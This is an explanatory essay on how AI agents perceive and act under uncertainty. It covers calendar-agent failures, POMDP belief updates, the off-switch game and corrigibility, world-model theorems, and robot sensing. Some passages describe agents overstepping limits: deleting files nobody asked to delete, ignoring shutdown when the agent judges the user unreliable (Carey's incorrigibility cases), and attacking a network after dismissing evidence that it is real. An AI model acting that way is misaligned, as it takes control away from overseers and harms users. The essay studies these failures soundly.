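# How AI agents perceive, reason and act, and what happens when they misread their situation

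## The loop and its parts

An AI agent is a computer system that works in a loop. It takes in information about its surroundings, forms a view of what is going on, acts, and then takes in information again to see what changed. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and the language-model assistants that edit files or manage calendars all work this way, though their sensors and actions differ. All of them act on their own picture of the situation, so if that picture is false, they can do damage even when they carry out their actions competently.

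A household thermostat is about the smallest complete example. A sensor measures the temperature at the wall, a rule compares the reading with the setting, and a switch turns the heating on or off. The heating warms the room, the next reading is higher, and the cycle repeats.

The *state* is the set of facts about the environment that matter to the task, whether or not the agent can see them. For a thermostat, the state is the room's actual temperature. An *observation* is the information the agent receives at one step, such as a reading from the thermostat's sensor. A *belief* is the agent's estimate of the state, which it revises as observations come in. Ideally, it gives a probability for each possible state. A simple thermostat assumes each reading is correct, so its belief is the same as its observation. The *policy* is the rule, or in newer systems the trained model, that turns observations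 and beliefs into actions. An *action* is what the agent does to its environment.

If a lamp warms a thermostat's sensor to 23 degrees while the room is at 16, the heating stays off, even though the rule and the switch both work. This is a *misreading*, a false belief that the agent acts on, either about the environment or about what the user wants. The user's *intent* is what they want done, including limits they leave unsaid. A thermostat can misread intent too. If someone turns the dial to 30 only to warm the room faster, the thermostat will heat the room to 30, which is hotter than they wanted.

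### Agents and programs that answer once

Computer scientists have never quite agreed on what counts as an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) start from a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. They object that every program meets this definition if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting. So they also require an agent to act over a period of time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later.

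The thermostat passes this test, but a payroll program fails it because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. Two programs can do the same job and differ in whether they are agents. A spell checker that runs over a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that corrects a person's text as they type might be. Franklin and Graesser concede that their definition fails in borderline cases and covers too large a class of things to be useful without further restrictions.

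A language model that answers a single question is more like the payroll program. It becomes part of an agent when surrounding software, the *harness*, carries out the model's requests and feeds the results back to it. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. In an agent, the model also largely determines when the loop stops. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent software, the loop runs until the model finishes, unless the developer caps the number of turns or the spending.

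Feedback is the important part of the loop for safety, because an agent's mistake changes the environment it observes next. The agent can notice the mistake from that observation, but the mistake may also grow as the loop continues.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant to "move Thursday's budget review with Dana to Friday afternoon". The review is a weekly meeting. The assistant uses Google Calendar's programming interface (API), which lets outside software read and change a calendar. The request is invented, but the API and its rules are real.

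In the first turn of the loop, the agent observes the user's message, the date and the list of tools that the harness supplies. It infers that the calendar has a budget review on Thursday, that the user wants this meeting moved rather than copied, and that the new time should also suit Dana. It does not yet know the meeting's length, its identifier in the calendar or when anyone is free. Its first action is therefore to request the user's events on Thursday and Friday and Dana's busy periods on Friday. The results show a one-hour event on Thursday at ten, tagged as one occurrence of a weekly series. On Friday, the user has nothing after one o'clock, but Dana is busy from one until three.

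The second turn starts from that reply. The agent infers that three o'clock works for both people, and that "Thursday's" refers to this week's meeting and not to the whole series. It sends an update for the single occurrence with a new start and end time, and asks the calendar to notify all guests. Under the rules on Google's *Events* reference page, fields that a request of this type leaves out stay unchanged, so the title and the guest list survive. The calendar returns the updated event, now on Friday at three. The agent compares this with what it meant to do, finds that they match, and tells the user that the meeting has moved. Since that message asks for no further tool, the loop ends. (By Anthropic's way of counting, the closing message is a third turn.)

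Parts of the state stayed out of view throughout. Dana may have a train to catch at half past three that no calendar records.

### Five places where the loop can fail

An agent can go wrong before it starts reasoning if an observation is wrong or missing. Google's *Freebusy* reference page describes an availability reply that can include, for each calendar, a list of busy periods and a separate list of errors. In a question on a programming forum, *google freebusy api method returning not found error*, a developer described requesting availability for two days in April 2019 on which the calendar held five events. The reply contained an empty busy list and the error "notFound". If a harness passes on only the busy list, the calendar appears free to the agent. Default settings can also leave out information. According to Google's *Recurring events* guide, a default listing returns the parent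 record of a weekly meeting but not its ordinary occurrences, so an agent looking for this Thursday's review would have to request occurrences explicitly.

If the same availability reply reaches the agent whole, error included, and the agent still takes the empty list for a free afternoon, it has misinterpreted the observation. Such errors seem to be common among failed runs. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed agent runs from eleven task settings and labelled each by the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Misinterpretation of a tool's output accounted for about a fifth of the failures in retail customer-service tasks and about a third in each of the other three groups of runs, or roughly 52 of the 170 overall. These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often agents fail. The retail runs also used GPT-4o, a model long since superseded,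 and the mix of errors may well have shifted.

The agent can also get the intent wrong. "Move Thursday's review" could mean this week's meeting or every meeting from now on, and those are different operations in the calendar. A request that fits several intents is an *underspecified instruction*, and the agent has to pick one reading or ask. Similar errors occur when a user describes an item instead of identifying it exactly. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must give one user access to another user's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the calendar's exact identifier and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in words. Some took the first match without checking it, and some made up calendars. These failures are not all about intent, because an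 agent may know which calendar the user means and still pick the wrong record. Turing sells test environments of this kind and does not report which models it tested or how many runs the two figures come from, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

Even when an agent understands the calendar and the user correctly, its action may not do what it expected. In Google Calendar, a list sent in an update replaces the old list, so an agent that tries to add a third guest by sending a list containing only that person removes Dana. Changing every later meeting in a series takes two requests, one to cut the old series short and one to create a new series. If only the first succeeds, the later meetings disappear. The test calendar in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has a simpler version of this problem. It has tools to book, check, cancel and list meetings but none to move one, so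 an agent must cancel and rebook. Among 500 failed tool calls that Turing analysed, 51% used the correct tool with wrong arguments and 23% used the wrong tool. The guest-list mistake is harder to notice than a failed call because the calendar reports the update as successful.

The calendar returns the whole updated event, so an agent that checks it can see that Dana is missing. The loop's last point of failure is when the agent does not check this result. Anthropic calls it crucial that agents get "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the output of a tool. Even a careful check has limits, because the success reply confirms only that the server stored a new time. In the example in Google's guide, a guest's response is still "needsAction", which means the guest has not replied. A successful update therefore gives an agent no basis for telling the user that Dana has agreed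 to Friday.

Failure studies tend to hide missing checks. Barke and colleagues use nine labels, none for a missing check, so they classify an unchecked mistake by whatever went wrong first. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, likewise classifies each run by its first unsuccessful subtask and leaves out errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. Both approaches are reasonable for finding root causes, but they don't count the misreadings that agents caught, which would show how much checking helps.

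### Misreading and bad choice

If Dana instead had no free hour on Friday afternoon, the agent might still book the review for two o'clock. It might misread its situation by mistaking a failed lookup for an empty calendar. Or it might understand that Dana is busy but make a bad choice, booking the review anyway because the user asked for Friday and the task would otherwise stay unfinished.

Dana's calendar looks the same whether or not the agent misread the situation, but the two failures need mostly different remedies. Clearer error messages, better sensors or a confirming question can prevent a misreading. They don't help when the agent already has the facts, which requires training, tighter permissions or a person who approves the change.

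Some cases are hard to place in this division. If an agent puts the chance of Dana being free at 60% and books without asking, its belief may be accurate, and its fault is the risk it took. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a separate category, "action mismatch", for agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, and it is unclear whether such an agent misread or chose anything. A published category can also include both kinds of failure. Barke and colleagues define "intent–plan misalignment" in one place as misinterpreting the user's goal, and in another as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent, so the runs under that label, about 13 of the 170, could belong on either side.

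To separate the two, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent believed when it acted. Researchers mostly look for it in what the model wrote. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a test in which a model can enter an override code that prevents a person's rescue. The grading instructions count the act as harmful only if the model understood what the code does and used it anyway. If the model entered the code because it believed this would send help, the act does not count as harmful, even though the person dies in the scenario. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that operate a computer. Its procedure examines the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to judge whether the harm was a goal or a mistake made while pursuing something harmless, such as selecting the wrong item on the screen. Both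 methods depend on the model's writing being a fair guide to why it acted.

Outside the laboratory, there is often too little evidence to tell why an agent did something wrong. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of AI systems that appear to pursue aims in conflict with their users' wishes. One example in its discussion of method is a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing a different objective, or it may have misunderstood the instructions or lost track of them. When in doubt, the study's classifier defaults to ordinary error. This sensibly guards against alarmism, but it probably classifies some bad choices as misreadings. The study also predicts that error will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviours as models get better at following complex instructions.

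To measure how often misreadings cause harm, researchers need to know both the number of runs and the number in which a false belief led to damage. Theory and published designs can show which errors are possible, not how frequent they are. In controlled experiments and tests with misleading inputs, researchers can change a single observation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Because they also choose the tasks, the resulting rates apply only to the test. Accident reports and reconstructions of individual transcripts describe real harm in detail but leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Records from everyday use cover far more runs, though they seldom show what the agent believed.

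## What theory says about acting on incomplete information

The calendar agent could not have known about Dana's train, however carefully it used the API. Most agents lack relevant information most of the time, and the standard mathematical model of this problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It describes how an agent should revise its belief after each observation, and when it knows enough to act. The model came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it with work on planning in AI.

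A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward, a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. It never sees the state itself, so it holds a belief b, where b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief in any state s′ should be:

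b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum (Σₛ) is the predicted probability of ending in s′. It adds up the chances of reaching s′ from every state the agent might have been in, weighting each by the old belief. The factor O(s′, a, o) then scales that prediction by how likely the agent's observation would be if it had ended in s′. The last term is the probability of that observation given the action and the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

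An agent that keeps track of its moves and observations can estimate where it is even when places look alike, which an agent that reacts only to its latest observation cannot do. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a row of four squares running west to east. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each ordinary square, then moves east and does not see the goal. It now assigns 10% to the first square, 45% to the second and 45% to the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, it assigns 74% to the fourth square, although that square looks the same as the first two.

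A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its next decision. The computation is correct only if T and O match the real environment, which is a demanding condition.

### The tiger problem

The standard test case for POMDPs, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has an agent standing in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

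At the start, each door has a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, so opening either one loses 45 on average. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.50 to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.50.

Let p be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 100/110, or about 0.91. After one sound from the left, p is 0.85. The agent is probably right about the tiger but should not open a door yet, because the expected result is a loss of 6.5. When p is 0.97, the expected result is a gain of about 6.7. In the long-running version of the game, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, and the agent's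 best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

Listening has value only because it might change what the agent does. The *value of information* is the improvement in the expected result from deciding with the information rather than without it, and an observation is worth getting when that improvement exceeds the penalty for getting it. In the tiger problem, the first sound is worthless alone, since it wouldn't justify opening a door whichever side it came from. It is useful because a second sound may agree with it, which would justify opening one. The two-sound policy averages about 2.7 listens and a net reward of about 4 per door opened.

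POMDPs treat checking like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly everything an agent does both changes the environment and reveals something about it. A robot that drives forward may find out that it is in a dead end, and one that stops to ask for directions loses time.

The 0.91 threshold depends only on the stakes. If a correct action gains G and a wrong one loses L, the agent should act only when its belief is above L ÷ (G + L). If opening the tiger's door lost 10, the same amount the correct door gains, any belief above 0.5 would be enough. If it lost 1,000, the agent would need a belief above 0.99, which takes a third agreeing sound. Irreversible actions therefore need stronger evidence. When an agent can undo a mistake, the loss is roughly the trouble of undoing it, such as sending another update to irritated guests after moving a meeting to the wrong hour.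 A belief strong enough to justify moving the meeting may be too weak to justify deleting the only copy of a file, since a mistake there would lose everything the file was worth.

Time pressure from further tasks, by contrast, gives an agent a legitimate reason to check less. In the long-running game, every extra listen delays the next prize. If the agent faced just one pair of doors, with no deadline, the same payoffs would favour waiting for a lead of three sounds, which earns about 5.2 on average, compared with about 4 for a lead of two.

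All of this assumes that the agent knows how reliable its hearing is. If listening is only 65% accurate, the best policy is to open a door only when one side leads by five sounds. An agent that believes its hearing is 85% accurate will misread this situation even if its arithmetic is correct. After two agreeing sounds, it will be 97% sure which door is safe, when it should be only 78% sure. Opening that door loses about 15 on average.

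### How a prior can bend the evidence

The belief an agent starts with, its *prior*, affects what it concludes from later observations. To update its odds of one possibility against another, the agent multiplies its prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first possibility than under the second.

Enough evidence can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to work out whether it is operating in a simulation or on a real company's network. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, which might be sensible if nearly all its earlier tasks were simulated. It then finds five independent clues, each three times as likely if the setting is real. Multiplying by three five times gives 243, so the odds become 243 to 99 in favour of a real network, a probability of about 71%.

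Now suppose the agent discounts each clue because a well-made simulation would probably include it too, and so treats it as only 1.1 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulation. Five such ratios multiply to about 1.6, which puts the probability that the setting is real at 1.6%. The agent would need 49 of these clues to pass even odds, compared with five when the ratio is 3.

These discounts are sometimes justified. If simulations really are that detailed, 1.1 is the correct ratio and the agent is right to remain unconvinced. But if the agent lowers the ratio *because* "simulation" already seems likely, it mistakenly counts the prior six times, once at the start and once with each clue. An agent can also become too confident in "real" by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If all five clues come from one web page, they count as one clue, and the probability of "real" should be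 about 3%.

Whether the bias does any damage depends on the stakes. Suppose an attack on the network has a value of 10 if the network is simulated and −100 if it is real. The agent should then attack only if it is more than 91% sure that the network is simulated. The agent that took the clues at full strength puts the probability of a simulation at 29% and stops, while the one that explained them away puts it at 98.4% and attacks. If the value of attacking a real network is −1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 99%, and even the biased agent should stop. Models have attacked real systems that they described as simulated, but determining whether this kind of bias was responsible would require their transcripts.

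### When the hidden fact is the user's goal

The state can include what the user wants. An agent can then treat intent like the tiger's position, with the user's requests, corrections and silences as observations. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the CIRL agent as uncertain about its reward function and learning about it by interacting with a human. Researchers also call such set-ups *assistance games*.

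*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models acting on incomplete information as a single decision in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) specifies that the human knows the action's value, which may be negative, while the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. Switching off has a value of zero.

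Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that clearing out a folder would help its user, worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would do harm, worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent asks first and the user always answers correctly, the user allows the helpful deletion and blocks the harmful one, so asking is worth 6 on average. An agent in this position gains from leaving the user in control. It doesn't need a separate rule to make it obey a "stop", because it takes the instruction as evidence that stopping is better.

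In the original paper, this advantage depends on the human choosing reasonably well and the robot being unsure what the human wants. If the user gives the right answer only a fraction q of the time, asking is worth 10q − 4. This beats acting only when q is above 0.6, the agent's own chance of being right. In this symmetric example, the agent should defer to anyone who judges the question better than it does. Interrupting the user also lowers the payoff, and if it does so by 1, q has to be above 0.7.

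Asking the user a question is like listening at the door. It is worthwhile when the possible readings of a request call for different actions, the user's answer is likely to be reliable, and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. With the ambiguous "Thursday's review", sending the wrong change to a dozen guests would be worse than asking one short question. If both readings led to the same update, asking would be pointless. Experiments have to establish whether language models ask in the right cases.

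*Inverse reward design*, a 2017 idea from the same line of research, applies similar reasoning to written goals. The agent treats its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as final, as agents normally do. In an unfamiliar situation that evidence is weak, so the agent should become more cautious instead of maximising what is written down. For example, a user who tells an assistant to "clear out old files" was presumably not thinking of the tax records on a shared drive.

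Critics object that these results hold only if the agent has the right kind of uncertainty. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an agent may ignore a shutdown command when the human is likely to choose badly, which follows from the arithmetic above. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that deleting the folder is helpful and thinks the user is right 95% of the time. It expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from asking, so it acts. If the true chance that deleting is helpful is only 60%, acting is worth 2 and asking would have been worth 5.5. An agent that underestimates the user's judgement will make the same mistake.

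Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the objection further. A shutdown command gives the agent a reason to stop only if it carries information about which actions are valuable, and a programmer's error can remove that information. Carey constructs cases in which mistakes in setting up the reward function leave the agent with no incentive to follow the command. If the agent's list of possible goals leaves out the user's real one, and every goal on the list favours the deletion, no command can persuade the agent that the deletion is bad. The agent can only conclude that the user has made a mistake, because updating its beliefs multiplies the probability it already gives each goal, and a goal that starts at zero stays at zero.

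The off-switch result still holds where its assumptions do, but the system's safety depends on the programmers having got the whole prior right, which is hard to check. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats Carey's warning that badly specified uncertainty can leave a system incorrigible. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, though he also describes difficulties with the simple ways of achieving this. In the folder example, the harness would block deletions until the user approved them, whatever the agent believed.

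### What a capable agent must have learned

A POMDP gives the agent T, the table of what each action does. A trained neural network gets no such table, and researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an agent needs anything like one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent does need something like it under certain conditions.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several kinds of things called world models, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an approximation of T with a limited error. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities in T never change, and that the agent has at least two actions. They also assume that the agent sees the full state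 and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short of a perfect agent.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then recover T. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the recovered estimate is off by at most:

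√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates P, the probability that an action leads to a certain outcome, by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The first goal requires the outcome to follow the action at most k times in n tries, and the second requires it to follow more than k times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it is pursuing. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows roughly how often the outcome occurs.

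For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.03 when n is 500. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. But for a rare outcome with a probability of 1%, the permitted error when n is 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could be generally capable in this sense without having learned that an action occasionally causes an accident.

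Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents that aim only for the immediate result of their next action. Nothing about T can be recovered from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one. They tested the main result in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved with longer goals at about the predicted rate. This is encouraging, although an office building or a file system has far more than 20 states.

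The assumption that the agent sees everything is a problem for studying misreading. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it, and also allows agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extension is weaker than it sounds, because in the proof the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random until the goal happens to be met. It may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying environment. Most real feedback is of this kind, since a user or a test program also judges success by what it can observe.

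Even where the theorem holds, it concerns an agent's knowledge of what actions do, not of where the agent is. An agent with a good world model can therefore still misread its situation. It might know precisely what a delete command does to a production server but wrongly believe that it is on a test server. Richens and colleagues also state that they proved a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

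### Can a text log replace a belief?

Many language-model agents keep no explicit belief. The harness adds each action and result to a text log, which the model rereads at every step. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that the log is no substitute for a belief. They accept that a complete log contains at least as much information, since one can calculate the belief from it, but they object to how a model uses the log. In the tiger problem, "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both justify a belief of 0.97. An agent that follows the theory treats the two sequences alike, but a language model sees two different texts and may act differently.

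One proposal keeps the belief in a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, which applies the update formula after each observation and gives the model only the resulting probabilities, not the log. The proposal includes a proof that the engine and model together depend on the history only through the belief, so two histories with the same belief lead to the same choices. The proof does not establish that those choices are good, which still depends on the model.

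The test used GPT-4o in three versions. One saw only the latest observation, one kept a description of its belief in its own words, and one used the engine. Each version played the tiger problem 40 times and 40 rounds of a simulated network attack, in which six machines are either vulnerable or secure and scans are unreliable.

| Version | Tiger: correct door | Tiger: mean return | Tiger: listens per game | Network attack: mean return (95% interval) |
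|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 | −5.40 (−17.4 to 7.0) |
| Belief in its own words | 32 of 40 | −12.00 | 0 | 7.87 (−5.2 to 21.1) |
| Belief-State Engine | 38 of 40 | 3.06 | 1.45 | −2.80 (−16.0 to 10.7) |

In every tiger game, the first two versions opened a door after one 85% reliable sound. Writing out a belief in words made no difference. With the engine, the model listened 1.45 more times on average, close to the 1.7 or so that the best long-run policy would need, even though the prompt gave it no threshold. In a further run, Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped the engine from using its observations, which fixed the belief at 50%. The model then listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, which is sensible for an agent whose belief never changes.

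But the evidence for the engine is weak. Its lead in the tiger problem is six games, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration for another comparison, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games (84%), close to the 80% for the versions without the engine. They write that the confidence interval for its return excludes zero, but the interval they report, −4.41 to 8.24, includes it. In the network attack, the three versions are statistically indistinguishable. That environment also lacked some parts, including any way for an attack to spread between machines.

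More seriously, the experiment didn't include an agent with a growing text log. The abstract describes six baselines, ten variations and a replication on an openly available model, but according to the body of the paper, the budget covered only three baselines, three variations and no replication. The main argument may be right, but this experiment doesn't test it. The results do suggest that an old model checked more before acting when it was given a correct probability than when it was given a raw observation.

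Someone also has to write down every possible state and the probabilities in T and O for the engine. That is easy for two doors, perhaps feasible for a documented network, and impossible for a person's inbox. Finding the exact best policy over beliefs is also computationally infeasible for all but small cases, so practical systems approximate it. And if the list of states leaves out "this company is real", the engine can never give that possibility any weight. It would then have the same fault as Carey's agent with the missing goal, while a model reading the raw log might at least pick out the company's name.

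### From the theory to trained agents

Theory cannot show whether trained agents behave this way. Training does not force a neural network to hold a probability for each state, update by the formula, or weigh its confidence against the stakes. An observer also cannot assume that an agent acts on beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that classical results in decision theory let one assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random.

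In the tiger problem, a single action doesn't show whether an agent misread its situation or cared too little about the tiger. An agent that opens a door after one sound may have overestimated its hearing and put the probability that the tiger was behind the other door at 0.97. Or it may have correctly put that probability at 0.85 but set too low a penalty for meeting the tiger. At 0.85, opening the door has a positive expected reward if the penalty is below about 57. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the sounds and the size of the penalty separately and see which changes the agent's behavior.

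## How vehicles and robots turn sensor readings into movement

A robot in a real building cannot keep a probability for every possible state, so its builders have to decide what it tracks, how it combines sensor readings and how long it may compute before it moves. Published designs record those decisions, which lets a reader work out which misreadings the robot is vulnerable to.

### Shakey's written model

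Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. Shakey followed a pattern roboticists call *sense-plan-act*. Vision programs turned camera pictures into a model of the surroundings. A planner then searched that model for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and another program carried them out.

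*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's reports, including the robot's model of its surroundings. The model started with 170 logical statements, such as INROOM(BOX1, RCLK), which means that a certain box is in a certain room. The statements carried no probabilities, but Shakey kept an estimate of how far off its recorded position might be. That estimate grew with every move. When it passed a set limit, Shakey photographed a doorjamb or another landmark, recalculated its position and reset the estimate.

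The reports also describe a planned experiment on coping with surprises. The researchers would ask Shakey to block a doorway with a box, and would then put a different box in front of a door on its route. Shakey would photograph the way ahead, find the obstacle, add it to its model as BOX3 and go round through another room. It would also assume that it could push BOX3, which the report calls perhaps optimistic. Shakey was to look for obstacles there because its model listed the room's contents as unknown. It would presumably have had more trouble detecting a box that someone had moved within a "known" room.

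Shakey's surroundings made its sensing much easier. Brooks points out in *New Approaches to Robotics* that the rooms were bare and carefully lit, with dark baseboards that made the edge of the floor easy to find. The builders replaced black paint on the blocks with red because black reflected too little light for the range-finder. In *Shakey*, a 2017 retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, Feigenbaum guesses that the robot travelled less than a kilometre in total.

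The pattern was also slow. Brooks writes that one pass through the cycle often took such robots one to five minutes or more, and the surroundings could change in the meantime. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) notes that when one step of a plan went wrong, a robot could carry out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Engineers spoke of "running researcher syndrome", after the person who had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. Shakey's monitoring program guarded against some of these errors by checking, before each step, that the conditions for it still held in the model.

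### Brooks's layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks replaces the central model with the *subsumption architecture*, a stack of simple behaviours that each connect sensors to motors.

The bottom layer keeps the robot away from objects. Twelve sonars send out pulses of sound and time the echoes. The program treats every detected point as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and it stops the robot if something is straight ahead. The next layer makes the robot wander by picking a new heading every ten seconds or so. The third layer chooses a distant spot and steers towards it. A higher layer takes control by replacing the signals inside a lower one, and if it doesn't produce any in time, the lower layer carries on.

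The physical robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Sometimes a sonar error led it to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot then drove forward until the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall, and stopped. Another module detected that it was idle and chose a new goal, but nothing in the robot detected that the first goal had been a mistake. The misreading was harmless because the bottom layer responded to the wall itself rather than to a map of where walls should be.

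A robot with almost no memory depends on what its sensors pick up now, which is the weakness of this approach. Gat gives the example of a sonar pulse that glances off a smooth wall and never returns. The wall vanishes from the readings, and a purely reactive robot may drive into it, even though it detected the wall a moment earlier. These robots also struggled with larger tasks. Herbert, a subsumption robot built to fetch soda cans, was ambitious for its time, but Gat knows of no record that it ever completed a retrieval flawlessly.

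Around 1990, several groups independently settled on a compromise. A fast controller with little memory handles movement, a slow planner works in the background, and a sequencer between them chooses which behaviour the controller runs. Two of Gat's rules for the controller deal with misreading. Any memory it keeps should expire after a fixed time, which limits how long false information can affect the robot. Since no routine on a real robot works every time, engineers should also design each one to detect its own failures, so that the slower layers can respond.

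### What cameras, lidar and radar miss

Self-driving cars have better sensors than Brooks's robot, but each type has blind spots that come from its physics.

A camera records brightness and colour, so it is the sensor used to read signs, traffic lights and brake lights. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from perspective, the usual size of objects or several views. As a result, a life-size person in an advertisement on a bus can look much like a pedestrian. Glare, darkness or dirt on the lens can leave nothing usable in the image.

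Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse takes about 0.2 microseconds to reach an object 30 metres away and come back, and good units measure the distance to within a few centimetres. Fog, heavy rain and road spray scatter the light. Very dark surfaces return little of it, the problem that made Shakey's builders repaint their blocks. Glass may let the light through, and a mirror may reflect it away from the sensor.

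Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and work at night. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object shifts the frequency of the reflected wave. But someone walking straight across the beam produces almost no shift. Radar also resolves angles poorly, so it may not separate a person from the parked van beside them. Metal signs and bridges send back strong reflections that resemble stopped vehicles. Some driver-assistance systems therefore filter out stationary reflections, and can ignore a stopped car as a result.

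### Combining the readings

*Sensor fusion* combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, weighted by their reliability. Suppose one sensor puts the car ahead at 20 metres and another puts it at 23. The first has a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 2 metres, and the second has one of 1 metre. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weight for each reading is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weights are then 0.25 and 1:

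(20 × 0.25 + 23 × 1) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 22.4 metres

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of the square root of 1 ÷ 1.25, or about 0.9 metres. It is more precise than the better sensor alone because independent errors partly cancel. This calculation is the belief update of a POMDP, applied to a distance, for an agent that starts with no information about where the car is.

The sensors' errors cancel less if they have a common cause. Suppose spray from the road disturbs both sensors, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The same weights now give an estimate with a true standard deviation of about 1.06 metres, but the formula still gives 0.9 metres. At this correlation, it would be best to use the second sensor alone and give the first a weight of zero.

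A fault that shifts every reading in the same direction is harder to spot. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its clock stamps all sensor data a tenth of a second late, each stationary object ahead seems 2 metres farther away than it is. Fusion does not reduce this error, and adding more sensors on the same clock would lower the reported uncertainty further without correcting it.

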